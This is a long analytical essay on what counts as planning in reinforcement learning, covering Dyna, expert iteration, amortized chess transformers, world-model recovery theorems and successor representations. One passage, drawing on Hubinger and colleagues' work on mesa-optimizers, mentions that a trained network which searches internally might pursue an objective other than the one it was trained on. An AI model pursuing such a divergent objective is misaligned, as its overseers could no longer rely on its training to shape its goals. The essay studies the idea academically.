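Taken literally, the textbook's account of decision-time planning is too narrow, because it has the agent plan again in every new state. An agent in S could work out "Left, then go on" and carry out both steps without using its model again. Most people would say that it planned both steps. Classical AI describes planning as a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal, which doesn't require the agent to search again after every action. Mattar and Lengyel's definition also allows the agent to select a whole sequence.

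But this case causes trouble for the removal test, because the result depends on when one deletes the model. Deleting it before the agent leaves S, while the agent is still working out what to do, prevents the agent from choosing, but deleting it once the agent arrives at A changes nothing. The same is true of the practised agent, except that the cut-off comes earlier. Deleting its model before the simulated updates would have left it with an empty table, and deleting it afterwards makes no difference. The strict reader therefore needs a reason to choose one moment over another.

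The obvious reason is that the predictions in S were about the agent's actual situation and determined what it did next, while the practised agent's updates covered states drawn at random, and no pending choice depended on them. This is Sutton and Barto's own criterion of whether planning focuses on the current state. The criterion is reasonable, but it gives up part of the original argument, because it depends on what the predictions were for and no longer on whether the agent still has the model when it acts.

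The distinction is also hard to draw in practice. A delivery robot could plan tomorrow's route overnight, knowing where it will start. It could then add instructions for what to do if a door is shut or the lift is out of order. If it kept adding instructions until it had one for every state it might encounter, it would have a complete policy. At some point it would have gone from planning a particular journey to background planning, but no single instruction would mark the change.

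The strict reader can avoid much of this by being careful about tense. The agent planned in S and is carrying out its plan at A. Likewise, the practised agent planned while filling in its table and isn't planning when it goes Left. The strict reading is then a claim about what an agent is doing at a given moment, and it seems right about all of these cases. But the practised agent's choice may still depend on planning. A strict reader who agrees that the agent at A is following a plan has to explain why the practised agent isn't also following one, only a much larger one made earlier.

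## The view that planning in the background is planning too

On the broad view, the practised agent is following a plan, and the simulated updates that filled its table were the planning. This view rests on Sutton and Barto's definition of planning as any computation that turns a model into a new or better policy. The definition doesn't restrict when the computation happens, so it covers Dyna as well as a chess program's search. Sutton and Barto acknowledge that other fields use the word differently.

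### From model to policy

The definition is wide enough to cover methods that work on whole plans, such as evolutionary methods that turn one plan into another. Sutton and Barto set those aside because they are hard to apply efficiently when outcomes are random, and concentrate on methods that search through states. They argue that all of these work in the same way. The model produces simulated experience, updates turn that experience into values, and the values improve the policy. On this account the methods differ only in the kind of update, the order of updates, and how long they keep the result.

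Background planning and learning from real experience use the same updates. The simplest planning method, which filled the table in the Left/Right task, is ordinary Q-learning with a model in place of the world. If the agent sets the value of going on from A to 10, whether that step counts as planning or learning depends only on whether the 10 came from the model or the world. The source still matters, because an agent without a model can update only the states it encounters, while an agent with one can update any state in any order.

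Alver and Precup write the definition of planning as a function that takes a model and a policy and returns a policy that is better according to the model. They then relate both kinds of planning to dynamic programming. In their account, decision-time planning resembles policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates a policy and switches to actions that look better. Background planning resembles value iteration, which repeats one-step updates that always take the best next value. A simple rollout method performs one round of policy iteration at the current state, and an exhaustive search continues until nothing changes. If the agent runs either policy iteration or value iteration to the end, it gets a policy that is optimal for the model.

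Recent usage also favours the broad view. The glossary of *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* defines background planning as planning that doesn't immediately improve the agent's next decision. This is weak evidence, since a technical term can contain the word "planning" without naming a kind of planning.

### A search as a list of small updates

The better argument is that a search and a series of background updates can be the same computation. Take the rat from earlier, which turns left or right twice and finds a reward of 0 or 4 on the left side and 2 or 3 on the right. Suppose it has a correct model of the maze, all its stored values are 0, the step size is 1, and there is no discounting. A depth-first search follows one branch to the end, carries the best result back, and moves to the next branch. Written out as one-step updates, it looks like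 this:

| Update | Where the rat is and which way it turns | Predicted reward | Best value after that | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left junction, left | 0 | None (end) | 0 |
| 2 | Left junction, right | 4 | None (end) | 4 |
| 3 | First junction, left | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Right junction, left | 2 | None (end) | 2 |
| 5 | Right junction, right | 3 | None (end) | 3 |
| 6 | First junction, right | 0 | 3 | 3 |

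The rat compares 4 with 3 and turns left. Sutton and Barto illustrate the same point with a larger tree and ten updates.

A background planner could make the same six updates overnight, but it could also make them in a worse order. If it began with the two updates for the first junction, both would come out as 0, because the values they depend on would still be 0. It would have to repeat them at the end, for eight updates in all. Drawing states at random usually wastes more updates than that. Once the values are right, the table is the same whatever the order of the updates.

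Both kinds of planner make the same six updates but differ in what they do with the results. A decision-time planner erases the six numbers, so it has to work out the 0 and the 4 again when the rat reaches the left junction. A background planner keeps the numbers and looks them up.

The strict reader is right that only the search serves a choice the rat is about to make, but planning can focus on the current situation to different degrees. Sutton and Barto's experiment on randomly generated tasks, with two actions in each state, shows a case in between. One planner cycled through every state and action equally. The other simulated episodes from a single start state, following its current policy with occasional random actions, and updated only the state-action pairs it encountered in those episodes. Both planners updated a lasting table, so both were planning in the background.

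With 1,000 states, the planner that worked outwards from the start state improved faster at first but more slowly later, because it kept revisiting states whose values were already correct. With 10,000 states and only one possible outcome per action, its advantage was large and lasted much longer. Sutton and Barto caution that the results are not conclusive, since they generated the tasks in one particular way. The design matters more here than the result, because when the start state is the agent's current state, this planner is doing something very close to a search. The only remaining difference is that it keeps the values.

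The equivalence is exact only when the values are stored in a table. In a neural network, an update for one position also shifts the values of others, so a network that has practised on many positions won't hold the same values that a fresh search would compute. Even with a table, the equivalence is between two ways of computing values. If the search was planning, it is hard to deny that the practised agent's simulated updates were too, but it doesn't follow that the agent is planning when it later reads the table.

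### Always reactive and always deliberative

Sutton and Barto describe a Dyna-Q agent as "always reactive and always deliberative". It uses its stored values to choose an action immediately in each new state, and it spends the rest of each time step on simulated updates. They think writers have exaggerated the contrast between reacting and deliberating, and Dyna-Q is a good example of an agent that does both.

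The remark makes most sense for an agent that is still learning. Suppose a Dyna-Q agent has been going Left for a long time and X stops giving a reward. On its next trip the agent finds no reward at X, sets the value of going on from A to 0, and records the new outcome in its model. As soon as one of its simulated updates samples Left from S, the value of Left falls from 10 to 0. When the agent is next in S, it compares 0 with 1 and goes Right. An agent that learned only from real steps would still have 10 stored for Left, and would make one more unrewarded trip before switching to Right.

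There is a strong case for calling the Dyna-Q agent a planner. It chose its action in S by comparing two stored numbers, but one of them was 0 because of a simulation it had run moments earlier. A strict reader can still say that the agent planned and then acted. However, the agent does both all the time, with the steps a fraction of a second apart, and as a whole it behaves much like one that looks ahead.

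The case for calling background planning a form of planning weakens once the simulated updates stop. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* describes one job of learning as "compiling planning results". Just as a compiled program can run without a compiler, an agent can then act on the results of earlier planning without doing any more planning.

### The objection from the frozen policy

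Suppose an engineer copies the practised agent's table onto a robot, without the model or any code for updating the table. The robot goes Left. None of its computation takes a model as input, so by Sutton and Barto's definition it is not planning. The strict and broad views agree on this, but they disagree about whether the work that produced the table was planning.

A stronger reply is that the planner is a larger system than the robot, made up of the policy, the model and the training loop, and that going Left is the last step of something this system did. Whether the reply works depends on where the system's boundary lies.

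*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to approach that question, although its aim is to define agents, not planners. On its account, an agent is roughly a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described agents as systems moved by reasons. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

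The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but because of ice it reaches the square it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips into the other. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the cheese is instead on the left 90% of the time, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left.

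Kenton and colleagues distinguish a change that applies to every episode, which the mouse can learn about from repeated trials, from a change to a single episode after the mouse has finished learning. A mouse that learns only from earlier episodes can adapt to the first but not the second. Kenton and colleagues also check that the mouse responds for the right reason. If its choice no longer affected where it ended up, a mouse that cared only about cheese would stop adjusting its choice to the cheese's location.

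They apply the definition to trained policies. A learned policy is generally not an agent, because it is frozen after training and won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They treat a thermostat the same way. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep working as before, but designers who knew about the change would probably have built a different thermostat. So the thermostat is an agent only when taken together with the process that created it.

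Suppose someone swaps the effects of the two actions in the Left/Right task, so that Left leads to B and Right leads to A.

| System | What it does after the swap | Adapts? | Uses a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The practised agent's frozen table | Keeps going Left | No | No |
| The same table with its model and simulated updates, once the model is corrected | Recomputes its values and goes Right | Yes | Yes |
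| The trial-and-error agent's frozen table | Keeps going Left | No | No |
| The same table with its learning process | Relearns and goes Right | Yes | No |
| The look-ahead agent with a model that nobody corrects | Keeps going Left | No | Yes |
| The look-ahead agent once its model is corrected | Goes Right | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns don't match. The trial-and-error agent adapts when it can relearn, but it has no model, so it doesn't plan under any account. The look-ahead agent plans under every account, yet it doesn't adapt while its model is out of date. The causal definition therefore can't serve as a definition of planning. It does support one part of the reply, that a frozen policy can lack a property the system around it has.

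The look-ahead agent and the frozen policy also differ in how they can be updated after the swap. If someone changes what the look-ahead agent's model predicts for each action, the agent can compute what to do. Someone can also overwrite the numbers in the frozen policy's table, but they must first work out what the robot should do.

### Where the boundary lies

The causal definition's answer depends on which parts of the world someone chooses to describe. Kenton and colleagues show this with a common reinforcement learning design, in which an actor picks actions and a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring. In their model, the actor's only goal is a high score from the critic, and the critic's goal is for its scores to match the real reward. At this level of detail, the design contains two agents. If the actions start to lead to different states, the critic adjusts its scores,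 and the actor changes only because the scores have changed. Described with fewer variables, the same design is one agent whose goal is reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate.

During training, the practised agent closely resembles an actor-critic system, with its lookup step as the actor and its simulated updates as the critic. The code is consistent with saying either that the updates plan and the lookup step carries out the plan, or that the agent as a whole plans.

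Kenton and colleagues accept that the choice of variables may affect whether their method finds any agents at all. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a stronger objection. The method needs a special kind of variable, called a mechanism, that represents how another variable behaves, such as the mouse's rule for choosing. But Kenton and colleagues never say what makes something a mechanism, and the same causal model can be written with or without such variables. The mouse example contains an agent in one version but not in the other. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* avoids the problem by defining its own measure without mechanisms. The criticism seems right, so defenders of the broad reading can't cite the causal definition as independent proof that the boundary belongs around the whole training system.

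This view needs a limit. The thermostat's designers presumably had some idea of how heaters work, so if the process of creation always counts, the thermostat is part of a planning system, and so is a printed bus timetable. The most useful limit is probably whether the planning process can still change the policy in use. In a running Dyna-Q agent it can, within moments. It still can, more slowly, when a company corrects its simulator every week, retrains a policy in it and sends the new version to its robots. If the company deletes the simulator and stops training, a change in the world would no longer lead to a new policy, though a different world during training would have led to a different one.

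Kenton and colleagues' remark about the designers concerns the past, while their mouse can still respond to a change. The fact about the past helps explain why a frozen policy suits its task so well, and the fact about the present helps predict what will happen if the task changes. Only the second is a good reason to say that a larger system is still planning.

On this view, a robot can stop being part of a planner overnight because of an event in a distant office, even if every number in its table stays the same. Similarly, a car can go out of warranty without any change to its engine.

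## Whether a policy trained by a planner inherits planning

The robot with the copied table acts on its own, wherever one draws the boundary of a planning system. Training with a planner could give a policy the planner's results, meaning good actions or accurate values, or information about how the world works. It could also pass on the planning procedure, so that the policy itself predicts what its actions will lead to and compares the predictions. Evidence that a policy has received one of these isn't evidence that it has received the others, and only the procedure would make it a planner on the strict reading.

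### The planner's results

Some of the strongest game programs learn from their own searches. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called their version expert iteration. A slow tree search acts as the expert and a fast neural network as the apprentice, and training repeats four steps:

1. The current network plays against itself, which supplies a set of positions.
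2. The tree search works out a move for each position.
3. A new network learns to reproduce the search's output from the position alone.
4. The new network guides the next search, which should therefore be stronger.

The output in step 2 can be a set of proportions. Suppose the search runs 10,000 simulations from a position and starts 6,000 of them with one move, 3,000 with another and 1,000 with a third. The network then learns to give those moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Training minimises

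−Σ (n(s, a) / n(s)) log π(a | s)

where n(s) is the number of simulations from position s, n(s, a) is the number that began with move a, π(a | s) is the probability the network gives that move, and the sum runs over the available moves. Nothing in the formula refers to what happened in a simulation after its first move. Anthony and colleagues note that a vector of well under a kilobyte can summarise the search's plans, so the network learns from a very small extract of the search.

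They tried this on a 9×9 board of Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. After training on about 400,000 positions, the network played without searching and won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. That search used no neural network and finished its simulations with random moves, so it was not a very strong teacher. Still, the network matched it while using far less computation per move. It probably didn't copy every move, since the first networks chose differently from the search in about 47% of positions. Many of these differences may have had little effect on its play, because several moves in a position can be about equally good.

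*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes AlphaZero in the same terms. AlphaZero's tree search improves on the current policy, and its network learns to predict the search's moves and the results of the games. But AlphaZero and the final Hex program also search when they play. A cleaner test of what a policy can learn from a planner would have the policy play without search.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) came close to that in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million human games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion action values and would have taken about 24 years without parallel computing. They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the values. The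 largest had 270 million parameters. To play, the program picks the legal move with the highest predicted value, much as the practised agent compares 10 with 1 in S.

The program reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign lost games while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs punish occasional tactical errors more severely. The rating also involved some search, because when the network rated its top five moves above 99%, the program used Stockfish to confirm this and then played the move Stockfish rated highest. The results of a separate tournament among programs were as follows.

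| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest transformer | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero's policy network | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations per move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero's policy network | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations per move | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, the transformer's teacher | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

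Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Ruoss and colleagues warn that these systems differ in their training and inputs, so small differences in the table mean little. But the 412-point gap between the transformer and its teacher, Stockfish, is large. By the usual rating formula, Stockfish would score about 91% against the transformer. Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, point out that the transformer was meant to distil a search algorithm, not to be the strongest possible player.

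The network learned something general about how Stockfish's search would rate a move, rather than just memorising positions. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data, and almost every new game soon reaches positions that nobody has played before. The term "amortized planning" fits this policy as well as any, because all the values it was trained on came from a search and it plays well without one.

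The word "amortised" is accurate in that amortising a cost means spreading it over later use, and Stockfish's search time is spread over every move the network makes. But the network benefits from that search without searching when it moves. The word also doesn't show that the network's values differ in kind from values learned in some other way. In the Left/Right task, the trial-and-error agent and the practised agent have the same table, although no planner produced the trial-and-error agent's.

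Converting a planner's results into training data can also discard information. Stockfish reports a forced mate as a number of moves, and Ruoss and colleagues converted all of these to a 100% chance of winning, so the training values didn't distinguish mate in three from mate in five. In won positions the program sometimes drifted between different ways of winning, and occasionally failed to win at all. The missing move counts are a more immediate cause of this than the lack of a plan.

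### Information about how the world works

A policy could also contain information about its environment that no single choice reveals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy that is good enough at enough different goals must contain the information needed to reconstruct a model of that environment.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions, in which the agent sees the whole state, the probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The policy takes a goal as an input. A goal may be a sequence, such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between such sequences, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If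 P is the probability that an action leads from one state to another, one can compute an estimate P̂ from the policy alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an action that works half the time, a perfect agent (δ = 0) with goals up to depth 51 gives an estimate within 0.1 of the true probability. If the agent is only half as successful as it could be, the estimate is still within about 0.14. The error can be larger relative to the probability when an event is rare. For an outcome with a probability of 0.01, the perfect agent's estimate could be off by 0.02, twice the probability itself. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent need not have learned about unlikely transitions.

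The proof gives the policy either-or goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. The agent can aim either for at most 20 openings in 50 pulls or for more than 20, and its first action commits it to one of them. If it is good at such goals, it picks the more likely one. Repeating this with other thresholds shows where its choice switches, and dividing that threshold by 50 gives approximately the probability that the lever opens the door.

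The assumption that the agent does well on every goal is very demanding, but Richens and colleagues found that the method can work without it. They trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them, but a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues for a similar conclusion when the agent sees only part of the state.

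The theorem doesn't cover a policy with a single fixed goal, such as the chess transformer. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be recovered from the policy of an agent that only has to achieve goals in the next step, even if it does so perfectly. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent was trained, so if a planner's policy contains a model for this reason, an equally good policy learned by trial and error does too.

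Stored values can contain similar information. The Bellman equation relates an action's value to its reward and the value of the next state. Q-learning looks for values that satisfy this equation in a given environment. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) present P-learning, which instead starts with the values and looks for a model of the environment that satisfies the equation.

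The Left/Right task shows how this works. Suppose rewards one step later count for 0.9 as much. The practised agent's table then has 9 for Left, 0.9 for Right, 10 for going on from A and 1 for going on from B. Someone who has this table and knows the reward for arriving in each state can work out what an action would be worth if it led to a particular state:

| If the action led to | Reward on arrival | 0.9 × best value there | Value the action would have |
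|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| A | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| X | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Left has a value of 9, so it must lead to A. Right has a value of 0.9, so it must lead to B, and the other two actions must lead to X and Y. The complete model can therefore be recovered from the table, even though the agent has lost its model. Without discounting, it could not be recovered, because arriving in any of S, A or X would be worth 10, and the table would not show which of them Left leads to.

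Letcher and colleagues prove that in finite deterministic environments, an agent's values for one goal are enough to recover a model of the environment for almost any choice of rewards. In stochastic environments, one goal is not enough in general, but at least as many suitable goals as there are states usually are. In practice, far fewer can be enough. They trained a model-free agent to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. Its values were only roughly right, but the model they extracted from them was very accurate. They then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model, including one that had to bring the joints to a particular velocity. That policy performed nearly optimally, although the original agent had learned only about positions.

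Letcher and colleagues describe this as a generalisation capability hidden in the agent. That is a little generous, because the information came from the agent but the researchers' programs did the planning. The original agent never reached the target velocity. One program extracted a model from its values, a second planned with that model, and the resulting policy reached the target.

An agent therefore need not consult a model that can be recovered from its policy. The practised agent in S compares 9 with 0.9 and does none of the arithmetic in the table above. Changing its entry for going on from A wouldn't change its choice in S. Richens and colleagues say their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a model, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)".

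As an extreme example, suppose a perfect planner fills in a table with the best action for every state, every goal up to some depth, and every level of progress toward that goal. The table satisfies the theorem's conditions with δ = 0, so one could extract an accurate model from it, even though the agent only looks up an entry when it acts.

Even an agent with an explicit model may store some of its predictive information elsewhere. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, later versions of Dreamer and TD-MPC, on three simple control tasks. Both agents could earn high rewards even though their models' predictions went wrong within a few steps. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the agents found task-specific shortcuts, or that their policy and value networks contain predictive information that makes up for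 the model's errors, but they didn't test which explanation was right. They also measured prediction on episodes with random actions, so some of the errors may come from situations that a trained agent rarely encounters.

### The procedure of predicting and comparing

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) distinguishes systems that have been optimized from systems that optimize. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching. Similarly, a training algorithm searches through possible network parameters, but the network it produces usually does no search of its own.

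A training algorithm can also produce a network that runs a search of its own, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. They compare training to evolution, which produced both plants that mostly follow fixed heuristics and humans who work out how to reach goals that evolution never presented them with. Their concern is safety, since a network that searches might pursue a different objective from the one it was trained on. The distinction between systems that search and systems that follow heuristics is useful here because it depends on what a system does internally, not on how well it behaves.

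Suppose a perfect planner works out the best move for every chess position and stores the moves in a table. A program that plays from the table would beat or draw with every existing engine. Like the bottle cap in Hubinger and colleagues' example, the program is a product of optimization but does not itself optimize. It plays the planner's moves without planning, so no number of games would distinguish the two.

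The case is less clear if the table contains values instead of moves, because the program must then compare the values of the legal moves and pick the highest. Taken literally, that is a search through possible outputs for the one that scores best on an explicitly represented function. The practised agent does this with two actions, and the chess transformer with about 30 moves per turn. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that outputs a move directly, without rating the alternatives. It would be odd to call only one of these versions a planner just because their outputs differ.

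The definition of planning therefore also has to require that the system search over predicted consequences, not just stored scores. A third version of the chess transformer comes closer to this because it rates positions. The program uses the rules of chess to find the position after each legal move, then picks the move whose position is rated worst for the opponent. Like the tic-tac-toe player, it looks one step ahead. In tests with small networks, it solved 77.5% of a set of puzzles, against 83.3% for the version that rates moves and doesn't look ahead. Ruoss and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the amount of training data, since there were almost 30 times as many rated moves as rated positions.

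Most trained policies are neural networks, so it is hard to see what they inherited from the planner. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, provide a case where the policies are readable programs. They gave an AI coding agent the source code of various simulated environments and had it write programs to act in them. The source code is a model of the environment, so the coding agent was planning by Sutton and Barto's definition, provided its reasoning about the code counts as computation with a model. The finished programs then ran without the coding agent.

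In one StarCraft battle, the program makes a long-range unit retreat if a close-combat enemy comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 units shortly after it has fired. Other rules tell the close-combat units which enemy to attack together. The programs won every test game on this map. The published rules are thresholds and priorities that don't simulate the battle. Choosing the 2.8 threshold may have involved predicting how a fight would go, but the program only compares a distance with it.

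For another program, written for a grid world with four rooms, the planner passed on information as well as results, and the program consults that information while acting. The source code specifies that each internal wall has exactly one opening, and the program uses this fact to fill in walls it hasn't seen yet. It needs 28.4 actions per episode on average, compared with 34.4 for programs written without access to the source code. A coding agent could also pass on the planning procedure by writing a program that searches its map for the shortest route.

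Zhang and colleagues also reduced how far the programs could see in four grid-world tasks. Success fell from 100% to 1% or less, then returned to almost 100% after the coding agent revised the programs once, using only the source code. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the programs failed mainly by misreading an input of a different size, but it does show that they had not acquired the coding agent's ability to work out new rules. Access to the source code also mattered less than one might expect, since a coding agent without it did just as well in five of 16 tasks and better in three.

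### When the table doesn't fit

A table of the best move in every chess position is impossible to build, and every real chess network has far fewer parameters than there are positions. The largest transformer had 270 million parameters and was trained on 15.3 billion values, or about 57 per parameter, so it could not have stored each value separately and must compute its answers. One might argue that the most compact way to compute good moves is to store the rules and look ahead. If so, training a small enough network on a planner's results would push it towards reproducing the planner's procedure.

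This is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it isn't a proof. A policy can also be small because the task is regular. In a corridor of a million squares with the reward at the left end, "go left" is a complete policy. A planner could have found it, but following it requires no prediction. Chess is much less regular, but it has many patterns that help rate a move without examining what follows. A network that has learned many of them would also be much smaller than the table.

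Letcher and colleagues cite a mathematical result about circuit size, but it doesn't show that small networks that play well must be searching. In some families of environments, a circuit that computes the dynamics can be exponentially smaller than one that computes the best action values. A small network could therefore have room for a model but not for the values. However, a network that produces its answer in one fixed pass is itself a circuit, so if it could compute the best values by running a small model internally, it would be a small circuit for those values, which the result rules out. In these environments, a small network can't compute the best values by any method, including planning. It might still choose well, because choosing requires only identifying the best action, and the result doesn't rule out a small network that can do that.

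A transformer processes its input in layers, each of which could in principle carry out another step of a search. Ruoss and colleagues found a hint of this when they varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same. Networks with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 54.7%, 40.5%, 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of the puzzles, respectively. Depth helped up to a point, as one would expect if the layers were looking ahead. But deeper networks can also build more complicated patterns out of simpler ones, and look-ahead gives no reason to expect four layers to do worse than two.

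A network's size and quality of play can show that it isn't a lookup table, but not whether it looks ahead or just recognizes patterns well. Telling these apart requires evidence from inside the network, and researchers have reported look-ahead in an earlier version of Leela's network.

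## Successor representations, between stored values and look-ahead

If X stops giving a reward, the practised agent can't correct its value of 10 for Left by changing one number for X, because an action value already has the rewards added in. A model keeps rewards and transitions separate, but the agent then has to work through the model to compute a value. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed storing something in between. The agent learns a table of how often it can expect to visit each state in future, called the successor representation, and keeps a separate list of each state's reward.

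Dayan argued that a learner should generalise between two states if similar states follow them. Two squares on opposite sides of a maze wall are close together on a map, but an agent may need twenty steps to get from one to the other, so the expected visits from each square will be very different.

### Expected future visits

The table depends on the agent's policy. Let T(s, s′) be the probability that the policy takes the agent from s to s′ in one step. Multiplying the matrix T by itself gives the probabilities for two steps, T³ gives them for three, and so on. Adding these up, with a discount of γ for each step, gives

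M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

The entry M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s, and the identity matrix I counts the starting state itself. The value of a state is

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

where R(s′) is the reward in s′ and the sum runs over all states. Once the agent has M, it can evaluate a state with a single weighted sum.

Some texts start counting at the next state instead of the current one. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, define M as T(I − γT)⁻¹. If γ is 0.9 and the agent goes Left, this definition counts A as 1 and X as 0.9, so Left is worth 9. Counting from the current state gives 0.9 and 0.81, so Left is worth 8.1. Both definitions lead to the same choice of action, because counting from the current state multiplies every future reward by an extra 0.9 and adds the current state's reward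 to every action's value.

An agent can learn M without first learning T. After each move from s to s′, it updates the whole row for s:

M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α [1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)]

Here 1ₛ is a row of zeros with a 1 in the column for s. The rule resembles the one for action values, with a count of visits in place of the reward, but it has no maximum over actions, so the agent learns which states follow when it behaves as it actually does.

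Suppose the agent starts with an empty M in the Left/Right task, with a step size of 1 and no discounting, and goes Left three times. After the first trip, each row it has updated counts only its own state. After the second, the row for A includes X, and the row for going Left from S includes A. The third trip adds X to that row. The same happens on the other side if the agent goes Right three times, and the rows for the two actions in S are then as follows.

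| Action in S | S | A | B | X | Y | Value if X pays 10 and Y pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The successor representation takes more storage than a table of action values. In the 47-state maze that Sutton and Barto used for Dyna-Q, a table of action values has 188 entries, the successor matrix M has 2,209, and a version of M with a row and column for every state-action pair has 35,344.

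### A changed reward and a changed route

Suppose several agents have learned the Left/Right task and all go Left. An experimenter then changes the task while they are away from S. In the reward change, X now pays 0, and the experimenter places each agent in X so that it experiences the new reward. In the transition change, X pays 10 and Y pays 1, as before, but A now leads to Y and B leads to X. The experimenter places each agent in A and then in B, and lets it continue from each. Each agent then returns to S and makes one choice. Right is the better choice in both tests, but no agent has had a chance to walk from S into the changed part of the task. For a fair comparison, assume that the models of the Dyna agent and the look-ahead agent list rewards by state, so that a visit to X is enough to correct them.

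| Agent | What it uses to choose in S | After the reward change | After the transition change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values | Two action values | Left | Left |
| Dyna, before any simulated updates | Two action values | Left | Left |
| Dyna, after enough simulated updates | Two action values | Right | Right |
| Successor representation | Two rows of M and a list of rewards | Right | Left |
| Look-ahead | Its model | Right | Right |

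The successor agent handles the reward change by replacing 10 with 0 in its list of rewards. Its row for going Left from S still predicts a visit to X, but that visit is now worth 0, so the agent compares 0 with 1 and immediately goes Right. It fails after the transition change because moving on from A and B corrects only the rows for those two states. The row for going Left from S still predicts a visit to X, so the agent compares 10 with 1 and goes Left, which now leads to Y.

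The agent fails here because it stores a row for each action in S. If it stored rows only for states and looked one step ahead, it would predict that Left leads to A, read A's corrected row, and go Right. This works only if the change is one step away. An agent that starts farther back would have to look several steps ahead or walk the route again.

The successor agent can also choose wrongly after some reward changes, because M depends on the policy the agent followed while learning it. In the two-turn maze, the rat finds 0 or 4 on the left side and 2 or 3 on the right. If it learned M while making the best turns, its row for turning right at the first junction predicts a visit to the box with 3 and none to the box with 2. If the experimenter then raises the 2 to 9 and places the rat in that box, the rat learns the new reward but still values turning right at 3, so it turns left for the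 4. A rat that looks ahead through both junctions would find the 9.

A rat that learned M while turning at random would find the 9, because M gives each box it can reach after either turn a weight of one half. Turning right would be worth 6 and turning left 2. Before the change, however, the same rat would have turned right and missed the best box, which was on the left, because the average was 2.5 on the right and 2 on the left.

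### Adding a model or replay to the successor representation

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated these failures in small mazes modelled on Tolman's experiments with rats. They wanted to know how much apparently model-based behaviour a brain could produce with the simple learning rules that researchers associate with dopamine. In the first test, the agent learned M by wandering through the maze at random. They then repeatedly placed it in a square with a new reward. When it returned to the starting square, it took the shortest path to the reward, which an agent with stored state values and a one-step look-ahead could not do. In the second test, a barrier blocked the usual route, and the agent learned about the barrier only by being placed next to it. On its next visit to the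 starting square, the successor agent still headed for the barrier, even though it could also compare the values of neighbouring squares.

Russek and colleagues tried two repairs. In the first, the agent learns T, the one-step transitions under its own past behaviour, and recomputes M from T before each decision. This agent took the detour but failed a third test, which resembled the earlier example in which the rat missed the 9. After the agent had made many trips to one reward, a larger reward appeared in a corner that it had learned to move away from. T reflected that habit, so the recomputed M predicted no visits to the corner.

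This agent poses a problem for using adaptation as a test of decision-time planning. When it chooses an action, it consults a model whose predictions help determine the choice. Yet it misses a reward it has already seen, because it assumes it will keep behaving as it did before.

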